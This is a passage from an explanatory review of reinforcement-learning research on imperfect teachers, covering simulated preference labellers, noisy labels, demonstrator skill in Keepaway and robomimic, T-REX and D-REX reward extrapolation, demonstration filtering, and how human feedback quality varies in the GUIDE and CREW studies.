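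The short-route specialist earned the most reward, but learners with this teacher did only slightly better than learners on their own, and after 400 attempts the two groups were collecting similar rewards. Learners with the polymath improved faster and reached a higher reward. The specialist had never visited some states, so its action values there were still the random numbers it started with, and its advice was arbitrary. New learners often enter such states. A single value of $C$ therefore can't show that the specialist is very reliable on its own route but close to guessing elsewhere.

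Cruz and colleagues propose choosing the teacher with the smallest standard deviation in visits. That worked here, but they compared only two teachers in use, and a program that wandered everywhere evenly and learned nothing would also pass this test. The measure makes more sense as a tie-breaker among programs that can all finish the task. The amount of experience isn't a good guide either, since the long-route specialist had the most and still had learned little about one region of the task.

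### Simulated judges with one fault each

In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues built a set of simulated teachers for preference comparisons. The learner had to make a two-legged or four-legged body walk, or make a robot arm press a button or sweep an object to a target. It never received the task's true reward. The simulated teacher used that reward to choose between two short clips of behaviour, and the researchers used it afterwards to score the learner. The general form is the Bradley–Terry model with two extra settings:

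$$P(1\succ 0)=\frac{e^{\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1}}{e^{\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r_t^0}+e^{\beta\sum_t\gamma^{H-t}r_t^1}}$$

$H$ is the number of steps in a clip, and $r_t^i$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip $i$. A teacher with a very large $\beta$ always picks the better clip, and one with $\beta=0$ picks at random. Lee and colleagues started from a perfect teacher and added one fault at a time.

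| Teacher | What it does |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Uses $\beta=1$, so it often errs on close pairs and rarely on easy ones |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma=0.9$, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip get about 65% of the weight |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Tying | Answers "equal" when the totals are close |

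They tested two algorithms. PEBBLE explores by itself before asking its first question, and later relabels all its old experience whenever the reward model changes. PrefPPO learns from recent experience only. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave both the same initial exploration and the same way of choosing questions. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with the largest gains on the robot-arm ones, but the same faults hurt both. Skipped and tied answers did little harm, while the stochastic and mistaken teachers often led to poor performance. (Lee and colleagues don't draw a separate conclusion about short-sightedness.)

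On the four-legged task, skipping and tying were even more useful than perfect answers. A perfect teacher picks a winner however small the difference, which trains the reward model as if the gap were meaningful. A tie trains the model to score the two options about equally, which is probably why tying helped.

The stochastic teacher's effect is odder, because its choices follow exactly the model that the learner assumes. Each choice carries less information without being misleading, and the learner could ask only a limited number of questions. The mistaken teacher is more like the bored one who clicks at random, and as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out, no reward function can account for its answers. Suppose clip A is clearly better than B, and B clearly better than C. With 10% of answers reversed, the teacher picks A over B 90% of the time, which implies a reward gap of $\ln 9\approx2.2$,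 and the same goes for B over C. The gap between A and C should then be 4.4, and the teacher should pick A almost 99% of the time. It picks A only 90% of the time, so the reward model can fit the three comparisons only approximately.

The model could still get the ranking right with unlimited comparisons, but with only a couple of thousand, a neural network can also fit some of the individual mistakes. Lee and colleagues tried a standard remedy, treating every answer as only 95% certain, but it barely helped.

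Later estimates of the tolerable error rate vary widely. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that Bradley–Terry reward models deteriorate once more than 10% of the labels are wrong. *TREND* (2025) reports high success on simulated robot-arm tasks with up to 40% of labels wrong. It trains three reward models that filter labels for one another, and it also gives the learner a few expert demonstrations as a second source of information.

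In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Li, Kethireddy and Das kept the algorithm fixed and changed the task. They used RIME, a method designed to detect and correct randomly reversed answers. These are the average final scores over five runs:

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
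| Running (HalfCheetah) | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Four-legged walking | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |

When wrong answers rose from 10% to 30%, the two-legged walker's score fell by 57% and the runner's by 27%. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the three tasks have no common error rate at which performance breaks down.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

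The two studies measure different things, so their results don't show that a teacher must be right 80% or 90% of the time. In the table-wiping task, advice stops being better than no advice when its accuracy falls to 80%. A preference learner has no such break-even point because it has no reward to learn from without the teacher, so Lee and colleagues compare it with a learner that receives the true reward.

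Even for action advice alone, reliability is only one factor. In an attempt of $n$ steps, the expected number of wrong actions that the learner takes on the teacher's word is

$$n\times L\times O\times(1-C)$$

For an obedient learner, a teacher who is 95% reliable and comments on every step causes as many wrong actions as one who is 80% reliable and comments on a quarter of the steps. The first teacher also gives far more good advice, so the two aren't equally useful. The number of wrong actions also grows with the length of the attempt. With $C=0.95$ and advice on a quarter of the steps, a 13-step attempt contains 0.16 wrong actions on average and a 200-step attempt contains 2.5.

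It also matters which steps the errors fall on, since some mistakes only waste time and others end the attempt. Suppose a 15-step task has three steps on which a mistake is fatal, and the teacher comments on every step and is wrong 5% of the time, an average of 0.75 errors per attempt. If all the errors fall on the harmless steps, the learner always finishes. If they all fall on the three critical steps, each of those goes wrong a quarter of the time and the learner finishes only 42% of its attempts, even though the teacher's measured overall reliability is 95% in both cases.

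A learner can also tolerate more wrong advice if it receives its own reward. The table-wiping robot loses a point immediately after a fatal grasp, so it can lower its estimate of that action even if the teacher recommended it. The preference learner can detect a wrong answer only if it conflicts with enough of the other answers.

### How well do programs stand in for people?

Cruz and colleagues needed 100 learners for each combination of settings, and a person advising all of them would tire or improve along the way. Taylor and colleagues agree that programs acting as teachers are excellent for getting statistically solid results, but say it isn't clear when those results apply to people.

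Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, looked at how 18 papers on robot learning obtained their feedback. Thirteen used simulated teachers, and three of those papers had no human participants. Most of the simulated teachers gave immediate and flawless feedback, so Huang and colleagues proposed adjusting them along five dimensions. They tested each dimension separately on a learner that combined Q-learning with TAMER and had to pick up and drop off a passenger in a small grid world.

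| Dimension | Meaning | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that get any feedback | Rarer feedback slowed learning |
| Delay | Time from an action to the feedback on it | Longer delay slowed learning |
| Accuracy | Share of actions that get correct feedback | Lower accuracy slowed learning |
| Strictness | How good an action must be to earn approval | With a lenient teacher, the learner did worse and eventually failed to learn |
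| Bias | Leaning towards praise or criticism | Little effect, unless the teacher only ever praised |

The lenient teacher approves of second-best actions every time instead of making random mistakes, so more of its feedback won't correct the learner. A test that varies only the error rate would not cover this kind of teacher.

Huang and colleagues then measured the five dimensions in 22 people, who pressed one button for good and another for bad while a robot arm tried to lower a cup over a small rolling robot. About half left some actions without feedback. Everyone took some time to respond, and 90% leaned slightly towards praise. Their accuracy fell short of the perfect program's, but the measure counts silence as a failure, so someone who comments on half the actions and is always right scores 0.5. Like Teegavarapu and colleagues' score for demonstrations, it also marks down sensible choices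 that differ from a trained policy's.

People's descriptions of their own teaching are an unreliable measure of how they teach. When participants adjusted a simulated teacher to behave as they did, eight set its accuracy to at least 99%, and seven gave it practically no delay. Only their settings for bias clearly correlated with their real behaviour, at 0.63. The correlation for accuracy was 0.33, which could be due to chance in a group this small.

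The model also gives each person fixed settings. One participant described tolerating failed catches at first and becoming harsher later to push the robot to improve. The robot was replaying recorded attempts, so people may change even more when the learner responds to them. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether an algorithm developed with their adjusted programs goes on to work better with real teachers. (Their model covers good-or-bad feedback. For corrections, the stalled-progress rule of Teegavarapu and colleagues is a similar attempt to reproduce when people act.)

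Adding independent random errors to a perfect program also assumes that every question is equally likely to get a wrong answer. Li and colleagues compared this with errors concentrated on particular pairs of clips, at the same overall rate. On the running task with 40% wrong answers, the learner scored 309 when the errors fell at random and 2 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model was least able to tell apart. No person can see which pairs those are, so this is close to a worst case. On the two-legged walking task, the learner scored 120 when the errors fell at random and 360 when they were concentrated on clips with similar movements. Mixing up similar clips does less harm because their true rewards are usually similar too.

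The same thing happened when Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, a program that judges images, as the teacher for balancing a pole on a cart. Its answers were wrong 45.8% of the time, barely better than chance, but the errors were mostly on images that looked alike. The learner ended with a score of −201, compared with −2,237 when the errors were random, even though the error rate was the same. With a larger model, which was wrong only 7% of the time, random errors at the same rate did less harm than the model's own, though that result comes from a single run.

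Methods designed to cope with random errors can also suffer from this. RIME, one such method, was not the best performer in 94% of the conditions that Li and colleagues tested on the running task, and in more than half of those on the two walking tasks, even though the competing methods could not detect errors.

People's errors also depend on how busy they are. In *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson (2023) had 18 people label photographs as cats or dogs while a program learned from their answers. The participants saw one, three, six or nine photographs at once and had four seconds regardless of the number. A simulated user that was always right labelled the same sequences. With one or three photographs, programs trained by people did about as well as those trained by the simulated user. With six, the programs trained by people started worse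 but caught up, and with nine they stayed behind. Showing people only the photographs that the program was unsure about, on average 62% of the total, kept its accuracy fairly steady as the workload rose.

The task was image labelling, so unlike in reinforcement learning, a wrong answer couldn't lead the learner into a worse state. But the task did produce a kind of error that a fixed error rate can't reproduce. Once the program had seen enough examples, it preselected its own guess and treated it as a human label if the person changed nothing. An overloaded person therefore confirmed the program's guesses, including the wrong ones.

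## Do better demonstrators produce better learners?

How much the demonstrator's skill matters depends on whether the learner also practises with a reward. A learner that does can end up nearly as good after watching a clumsy demonstrator as after watching a competent one, although it usually takes longer. The demonstrator's skill has a much larger effect on the final performance of a learner that only copies recordings.

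### Three people play Keepaway

Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, tested a learner that could practise. Their task was Keepaway, a simulated football exercise in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers inside a 20-metre square. The keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to the nearer or farther teammate. The state consists of 13 distances and angles, and the reward is the time the ball stays in play.

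In their method, Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), a person first plays the game from a keyboard while the system records each state and choice. A rule-learning program then compresses the recording into a short list of if–then rules. For one teacher, the program reduced 20 games, lasting less than three minutes in total, to four rules. Three covered when to pass, and the last was to hold the ball otherwise. These rules predicted the teacher's choices with 87% accuracy. The learner then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning (SARSA, as in the table-wiping experiment), with the rules biasing its early choices.

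Taylor and colleagues tried three forms of bias. One adds a bonus of 10 to the value of whichever action the rules suggest. Another gives the learner an extra action, "do what the rules suggest", whose value it learns like any other. The third, policy reuse, has the learner follow the rules with a probability that shrinks over time, and otherwise explore or act on its own values. Learners with these biases took 8 to 10 hours of simulated play to reach an average game of 14 seconds, compared with 13.5 hours for learners without demonstrations.

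The researchers then used policy reuse to compare three teachers. Teacher A had years of research experience with Keepaway. Teacher B was new to it and practised about 100 games before recording. Teacher C was an expert in learning from demonstration but had practised only 10 games. Each recorded 20 games. Teacher B also recorded another 20 with the simulator running about five times too fast, and 20 more without being allowed to pass to the farther teammate.

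| Demonstrations | Teacher's average game (s) | Learner's head start (s) | Learner's final average game (s) | Total over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 14.3 | 380 |
| Teacher A | 10.4 | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 |
| Teacher B | 10.5 | 3.35 | 15.7 | 423 |
| Teacher C | 11.3 | 0.15 | 16.2 | 424 |
| Teacher B, too fast | 4.3 | −2.37 | 16.0 | 401 |
| Teacher B, one pass forbidden | 5.2 | −1.26 | 16.0 | 404 |

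(The head start is how much longer the learner's games last before any training than those of a learner without demonstrations. The total adds up the average game length at every hour of a 30-hour run.)

Every set of demonstrations significantly raised the total. In a thesis that includes this experiment, Suay (2016) concludes that demonstrations can improve a learner's eventual performance "regardless of the skill level". But the three teachers played about equally well, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of skill. Among these three, the improvement in final performance was statistically significant only for B and C, not for the most experienced teacher.

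The handicapped recordings are a better test, because the same person's average performance fell by half or more. These poorer demonstrations slowed learning but didn't significantly change the learner's final performance. Its gain in total reward over a learner with no demonstrations fell from 43 points to 24 and 21, and it began worse than that learner.

That makes sense because a learner without demonstrations reached 14.3 seconds (first row of the table), longer than any teacher's average. The teachers' skill was therefore not going to limit how well the learners could perform.

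Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the quantity of demonstrations may matter more than their quality, because halving A's recordings from 20 games to 10 significantly reduced the head start. However, the 10 randomly chosen games were also worse, averaging 7.5 seconds compared with 10.4 for all 20. Similarly, their comparison of the longest and shortest games by A and C doesn't isolate the effect of quality, because the longest games contained nearly four times as much play. Training on the longest games gave a total of 431, compared with 419 for the shortest.

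### Six operators and a robot that can't practise

The results differ for robots that learn purely from recordings. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (known as robomimic, after its software), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked six people to control simulated robot arms with smartphones. They graded two operators as better, two as okay and two as worse, based on experience. Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations of each single-arm task. To put a square nut on a rod, the better pair took 185 steps on average, the okay pair 265 and the worse pair 357.

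The researchers trained six algorithms on each pair's 100 demonstrations. BC is plain behaviour cloning. BC-RNN is cloning with a network that remembers recent steps, and HBC first predicts a state to aim for and then copies the way there. BCQ and CQL are offline reinforcement learning, which estimates action values from recordings that include a reward for success. IRIS combines memory with learned values. These are the success rates in per cent:

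| Task and operators | BC | BC-RNN | HBC | IRIS | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into bin, worse | 57 | 92 | 79 | 77 | 29 | 4 |
| Can into bin, okay | 72 | 95 | 97 | 96 | 58 | 22 |
| Can into bin, better | 83 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 62 | 21 |
| Nut onto rod, worse | 22 | 39 | 45 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Nut onto rod, okay | 27 | 45 | 52 | 42 | 7 | 0 |
| Nut onto rod, better | 59 | 66 | 61 | 60 | 32 | 1 |

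With plain cloning, using recordings from the better pair of operators instead of the worse pair raised success by 27 points on the can task and 37 on the nut task. A learner with memory nearly eliminated this difference on the can task but not on the nut task, where precision matters more. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, nearly every method reached at least 93% success when trained on all six operators' recordings together, so the differences between operators hardly showed.

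The figures are rough because each grade includes only two people, whose habits may differ in ways unrelated to skill. Each score is also the best the learner reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs. A developer without a simulator to test every saved version might pick a much worse one.

Mixing demonstrations of different grades helped some learners and hurt others. On the nut task, adding the worse pair's 100 demonstrations to the better pair's lowered plain cloning from 59% to 47% and BCQ from 32% to 15%, but raised BC-RNN from 66% to 73%. Adding the okay pair's demonstrations instead raised BC-RNN by almost the same amount, to 74%.

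The two kinds of cloning probably differ here because of the car-and-post problem. BC-RNN outputs a mixture of several possible actions, and its memory gives it some chance of continuing in the style it started with. When Mandlekar and colleagues made it output a single action instead, its success on the pooled recordings dropped substantially, including a relative drop of 58% on a two-arm task.

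### Why practice makes the difference

The Keepaway learner can detect a bad rule by trying a different action and getting a longer game. Robomimic's learners never move the robot during training, so the copying methods keep the operators' slow or wasteful habits.

BCQ and CQL do receive a reward, but only for recorded actions. Mandlekar and colleagues tested them on putting a can in a bin. From each of 100 starting positions, one experienced operator recorded a successful attempt and another in which they tossed the can away. Recognising the good attempts should have been enough for near-perfect success, since BC-RNN achieves that with 100 good demonstrations alone. Trained on both kinds, BCQ succeeded 45% of the time and CQL 6%, while BC-RNN, which ignores the reward, succeeded 70% of the time.

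BCQ did beat plain cloning on recordings of a partly trained program lifting a cube, scoring 91% to cloning's 65%. Human demonstrations are harder to learn from because people act on memory and on the quirks of the controller as well as on what they see.

The tasks also differ in how much they depend on having a teacher. Given time, reinforcement learning solves Keepaway without one. Mandlekar and colleagues could get it to solve only the two easiest of their simulated tasks, even after substantial tuning. On the harder tasks, whether the learner ever succeeds may depend on the demonstrations.

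A learner with a reward can also do badly if it keeps relying on poor demonstrations. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) recorded people in virtual reality making 100 attempts to drive a nail with a simulated robot hand. Over half the attempts failed. TD3, a standard algorithm that uses no demonstrations, scored 2,628 on the task. SACfD, which pretrains on the demonstrations and then keeps them in its pool of experience, scored 205. But DDPGfD uses demonstrations in the same way and scored 5,283, and all three algorithms differ in other respects, so the bad demonstrations may not explain the whole gap between TD3 and SACfD.

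Liu and colleagues' proposed method scored 9,327. It clones the demonstrations and uses the clone to suggest actions during the first half of training. It also penalises the learner for departing from the clone, with a weight that falls steadily to zero by the end of training.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, let the learner decide when to stop copying, state by state. Their Q-filter applies the copying penalty only where the learner's value estimates favour the teacher's action over its own:

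$$L=\sum_i \left\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\right\|^2\ \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\right]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In one task, a simulated arm had to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and only 7 of the 100 human demonstrations succeeded. The learner still trained about twice as fast as one without demonstrations.

A second technique also helped by relabelling a failed attempt as if the target had been where the puck stopped, so that a shot that missed one target became a demonstration of how to hit another. Relabelling works well for errors of aim, but it wouldn't help much if the operator dropped the puck on the floor.

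The Q-filter needs reasonable value estimates, which the learner doesn't have early in training. When Liu and colleagues added a similar filter to their own method, the score of a simulated four-legged walker fell from 4,704 to 1,809, and two other simulated bodies also did worse. They suspect that early misjudgements made the learner discard useful guidance. The demonstrations in this test came from a partly trained program, not from people.

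### Learning from the gap between attempts

A learner without a reward can sometimes infer one from a teacher's better and worse attempts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called T-REX. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and a reward model learns to assign higher total reward to higher-ranked ones, using the same Bradley–Terry formula used for preference comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises the learned reward.

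A simulated robot might run 2, 5 and 9 metres in three attempts, ranked from worst to best. A reward for moving forward explains the ranking, and a learner that maximises this reward could learn to run further than 9 metres. Cloning the best attempt would only train it to match that distance. But the method depends on the reward model identifying the right difference between the attempts. If the better attempts also last longer, the model might reward duration instead of distance.

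Something like this happened in Pong when Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from programs at different stages of training. The learned reward came to favour long games without a clear winner, though the learner still slightly beat the best demonstration (−2 compared with −6). Across the eight games, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. In Hero it scored zero, compared with 13,235.

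The most striking result was in Q\*bert, where the learner scored 32,346 and the best demonstration scored 800. It is also the hardest result to credit to the method, because the learned reward predicted scores poorly beyond the range of the demonstrations. The learner had found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed.

A separate test on five games used demonstrations from novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX significantly outperformed the best human attempt in three games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

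True scores aren't usually available, so Brown and colleagues also paid people online to compare videos of the program-made demonstrations. For each pair, they took the most common of six answers. These rankings agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX's performance didn't drop much until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

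This method needs demonstrations that differ in quality so that they can be ranked, which makes a beginner who improves more useful than a demonstrator who always performs equally well. When the researchers ranked a program's attempts by when it made them, assuming that later attempts were better, the learners did about as well on most of the running and hopping tests as they did with true rankings.

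D-REX does not need people to rank demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the demonstrator, run the clone with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions, and rank the noisier attempts lower. T-REX then learns a reward from that ranking. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, the learners could significantly outperform the demonstrator. The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the clone worse.

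The second assumption is reasonable when the demonstrator's errors are random, but it can fail when the demonstrator has a consistent fault. A clone that always brings the plug down 2 mm to the left of the socket never succeeds, but with a little noise added it sometimes will. D-REX would rank those successes below the noise-free clone's failures.

The same paper gives a condition that guarantees that the learner will beat its demonstrator. Write $J(\pi^*)$ for the best achievable total reward, $J(D)$ for the demonstrations' average, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ for the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ for how far the learner's pattern of visited states is from the best policy's. The learner is certain to do better if

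$$J(\pi^*)-J(D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward error of at most 0.01 per step, the last term is 2. The demonstrator must then fall short of the best possible total by more than 2 points, plus whatever $\epsilon_\Phi$ adds. A near-expert may not fall that far short. A poor demonstrator will, but poor demonstrations probably also make it harder to learn an accurate reward, which raises the right-hand side.

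Rankings can reduce that error quickly. If each ranked pair were a random constraint on the true reward, seven pairs would rule out 99% of the candidate reward functions. Pairs made by adding noise to a single clone are not random in this sense, so a real learner would presumably need more pairs.

### Which demonstrations to keep

If nobody can supply a reward or a ranking, a developer can still discard some demonstrations. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded, or even how well it went, isn't enough to decide which ones to keep. In Keepaway, teachers A and B kept the ball for almost the same time, yet B's recordings gave the learner a head start of over three seconds and A's gave none. Taylor and colleagues could not explain the difference.

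*TUCO* (2026) distinguishes curation methods that evaluate a demonstration by its own properties, such as its consistency with the others, from methods that evaluate it by its usefulness to a particular policy.

*Learning from the Best* (2026) scores each demonstration on the smoothness of its movement, using a measure from rehabilitation medicine, and on the shape of its path. On the simulated Transport task, keeping the smoothest 50 of 300 demonstrations gave a 16% higher success rate. On a real robot that pushes a block, filtering by path shape gave a 20% improvement with half the data. The paper's explanation is that smoother operators act more consistently in any given state, so the errors that compound in a cloned policy are smaller.

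In the Transport experiment, the filter discarded five out of six demonstrations. Some may have been useful, because a fumbled grasp makes a recording less smooth but also shows the learner a recovery.

Methods that judge a demonstration's usefulness mostly rely on influence functions, which estimate how the trained policy's results would change if that demonstration counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the policy each time. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that a straightforward version, which averages influence over all held-out examples, tends to select near-duplicates and leave much of the state space uncovered. It instead scores each recorded action by its greatest influence on any single held-out example, so an action that matters a great deal in one rare situation keeps a high score. The method removed failed attempts and significantly improved the policies trained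 on the remaining data.

Which demonstrations a filter should remove depends on the task. *CUPID* (2025), which also uses influence functions, describes a bookshelf task on a real robot arm where the demonstrations to remove were those with a spurious correlation, meaning that an irrelevant feature of the scene coincided with what the operator did. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) covers the same task and two others. In one, the demonstrations to remove were the lower-quality ones. In the other, tucking a box, it was better to remove those in which the operator slid the box, which looks more like a choice of technique than a lack of skill.

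Agreement between demonstrators is hard to separate from skill in the existing data. On robomimic's nut task, BC-RNN succeeded 84% of the time with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, and 74% with 200 from the "better" and "okay" pairs of operators combined. The single operator was presumably more consistent in technique, but was also faster, taking 151 steps compared with 225.

Filtering is most tempting with non-expert teachers, who also put the most effort into each discarded demonstration. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) had participants, including an older adult, steer a real arm to open a microwave, and compared training on all of a person's demonstrations with training on the best 60%. On recordings of the can and nut tasks, its measure identified bad demonstrations more accurately than CUPID.

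A developer can also keep all the data and give the better parts more weight. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this by estimating each demonstrator's expertise from the data. Keeping everything avoids the risk that a filter tested with one learner will remove demonstrations that would help another. In robomimic's mixtures, dropping the worse pair's recordings from the nut task would have improved plain cloning by 12 points but worsened BC-RNN by 7.

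## Do some people train agents better than others through feedback?

Some people probably do train agents better than others through feedback, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Someone who only scores the agent's behaviour doesn't have to steer a robot, so being clumsy at the controls can't spoil their feedback the way it spoils a demonstration. They still have to follow what the agent is doing, react in time and decide what deserves a good score. Two people can also give different scores without either being wrong, if they mean different things by a score.

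### Fifty people, three games and a mouse

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE, their method for learning from live feedback, with 50 adults who had no training in the algorithm or the games. Each person watched an agent play and scored it continuously by the position of their mouse pointer in an on-screen window.

The learner played three games. In Bowling, it chooses where to release the ball, when the ball should start to curve, and in which direction. It earns a point for each pin. In Find Treasure, it has 15 seconds to search a maze it can only partly see. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure. Hide-and-Seek has the same rewards, but the target is another character that moves around and runs away when the learner comes close.

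At each step, GUIDE adds the person's score to the game's own reward,

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{human}}+r_t^{\text{game}}$$

and trains the learner on the sum with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Treating scores as rewards in this way is what makes praise loops possible. The two maze games offer some protection, because each step costs a point and praise has to exceed that before wandering around becomes profitable.

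While the person is teaching, a neural network learns to predict their scores from the state and the action. After ten minutes the person stops, and the network supplies the scores for another ten. It can average out the person's random slips but will reproduce any consistent misjudgement. It may also have to score play that is better than anything the person saw. Zhang and colleagues checked that the network gave sensible scores on new attempts, but only by looking at examples.

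Before the games, everyone took six short tests with six trials each.

| Test | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball with a target on the other side of the screen, by eye |
| Reflex | Clicks as soon as the screen turns from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | Watches a ball move in a fixed pattern, then predicts where it will be a second later |
| Mental rotation | Finds the one shape of three that can't be rotated to match a target |
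| Mental fitting | Finds the one piece of three that fits together with a target |
| Spatial mapping | Watches a video of a character moving through a maze with a narrow view, then picks out the maze from three |

In Bowling, the learners with teachers did about as well as those without. In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's without a teacher, and GUIDE reached the same level in half the time. The average over all 50 people was well above unguided learning in both maze games, so ordinary people with no preparation were, on average, useful teachers.

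Learners trained with feedback from the 15 people with the highest test scores did better still, coming closer to the performance of learners trained on a reward the researchers wrote by hand. That reward favoured exploring until the target came into view, then approaching it.

Part of the benefit seems to come from better exploration. After two minutes of feedback, learners with a top-15 teacher were uncovering the treasure maze faster than unguided ones. The unguided learners caught up on this measure later in training, so good feedback helped learners explore well sooner than they would have alone.

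Comparing the top 15 with all 50 makes the difference between people look smaller than it is, because the 50 include the 15. If the top 15 average $x$ and the other 35 average $y$, the gap is

$$x-(0.3x+0.7y)=0.7(x-y)$$

A gap of 7 points between the top 15 and the whole group would therefore mean a gap of 10 points between the top 15 and everyone else.

### How strong is the link?

Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 between people's test rankings and the performance of their learners, with a p-value of 0.001. A Pearson correlation can't be larger than 1, and no corrected value seems to have appeared. A misplaced decimal point wouldn't explain the reported p-value, because a correlation of 0.75 among 50 people would have a p-value below one in a billion. The number could be the slope of a fitted line, which can take any value.

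The p-value gives another way to estimate the correlation. For $n$ people, the usual test statistic is

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With 50 people, a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to $t\approx3.5$ and so $r\approx0.45$. If the p-value is right and the analysis included everyone, the tests account for about 20% of the variation in how well the learners did. The top 15 people would be expected to produce learners about half a standard deviation better than average, which is a real advantage for a group. If both quantities are normally distributed, the person with the higher test score in a random pair would train the better learner roughly 65% of the time, so the scores are a weak basis for judging an individual.

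Mental rotation and mental fitting were the best predictors of overall success. People with faster reflexes tended to do better in Hide-and-Seek. Links like this one, between a single test and a single game, are less certain than the overall link, because six tests and three games make 18 pairs, and about one of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance.

### Better judgement or quicker reactions?

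A high score on these tests could reflect things other than good judgement. Most of the tests are timed and all are taken on a computer, so someone who plays a lot of video games might do well both on them and at following a character through a maze. Scores could also reflect effort. A participant who is mainly interested in the $20 will rush through the shape puzzles and then give careless feedback, so test scores and feedback quality will be correlated even if spatial ability has no effect on teaching.

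Reaction time is a trickier problem, because the algorithm itself puts slow people at a disadvantage. GUIDE shifts the scores back by 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other games to match each score with the behaviour that prompted it. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves, and used the same delays for everyone.

Suppose the learner turns into a dead end at second 4 and turns back out at second 5. A teacher who takes one second to react lowers the score at second 5, and GUIDE correctly assigns the lower score to the turn into the dead end. A teacher who takes two seconds lowers the score at second 6, and GUIDE assigns it to second 5, when the learner was turning back out. The second teacher has therefore taught the learner not to leave dead ends, even though both teachers noticed the same mistake and judged it the same way.

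The result for reflexes in Hide-and-Seek fits this explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also suggest, because the game changes quickly and a prompt response is more likely to land on the right action. Researchers could check this fairly easily by showing each person a few obvious mistakes at known moments, measuring how long the score takes to drop, and using that person's delay in training. If the gap between the top scorers and everyone else shrank, some of what looked like poor judgement was due to the wrong delay setting. The reflex test alone wouldn't provide this delay, because deciding whether a route through a maze is sensible takes longer than noticing a change of colour.

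### The same tests with another algorithm

*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024) used the same games and tests with a different learning method. Participants pressed a button for good or bad, and the agent learned through a version of Deep TAMER, which is TAMER with a neural network that predicts the teacher's scores. Deep TAMER doesn't use the game's reward. Participants taught for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each of the other games.

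Again, the 15 highest scorers trained better learners than the group as a whole, most clearly in Find Treasure. Trainers' overall test scores correlated positively with their learners' performance in all three games, but the correlation was statistically significant only in Find Treasure. In that game, people who did well at rotation, fitting and predicting the ball's movement also trained better learners. In Hide-and-Seek, as in GUIDE, it was people with quick reflexes who trained better learners. Zhang and colleagues describe these as early explorations and draw no general conclusion from them.

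CREW has a similar timing problem. In its two maze games, each button press applies to actions taken between 0.2 and 1 second earlier. If a person takes 1.2 seconds to respond, none of their feedback is applied to the action they had in mind.

CREW may not have tested a new group of people. Both studies came from the same laboratory, and each had 50 participants who took the same six tests and received $20. Neither paper says whether they were the same 50 people. GUIDE includes a comparison of the two kinds of feedback from one participant on one task, which suggests that at least some people did both. If the groups overlap, CREW shows that the pattern holds for a second algorithm, but not that it holds for other people.

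The choice of algorithm also made a large difference. With all 50 people as teachers, GUIDE's success rate in the maze games was up to 40 percentage points higher than the Deep TAMER version's, and more people got their learner to any given level. GUIDE's continuous scores carry more information than button presses, but its learner also received 10 points whenever it found the target, and the Deep TAMER learner didn't. As with the Keepaway players, a learner with its own reward can make up for some of its teacher's mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the continuous scores contributed.

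### Praise for what comes next

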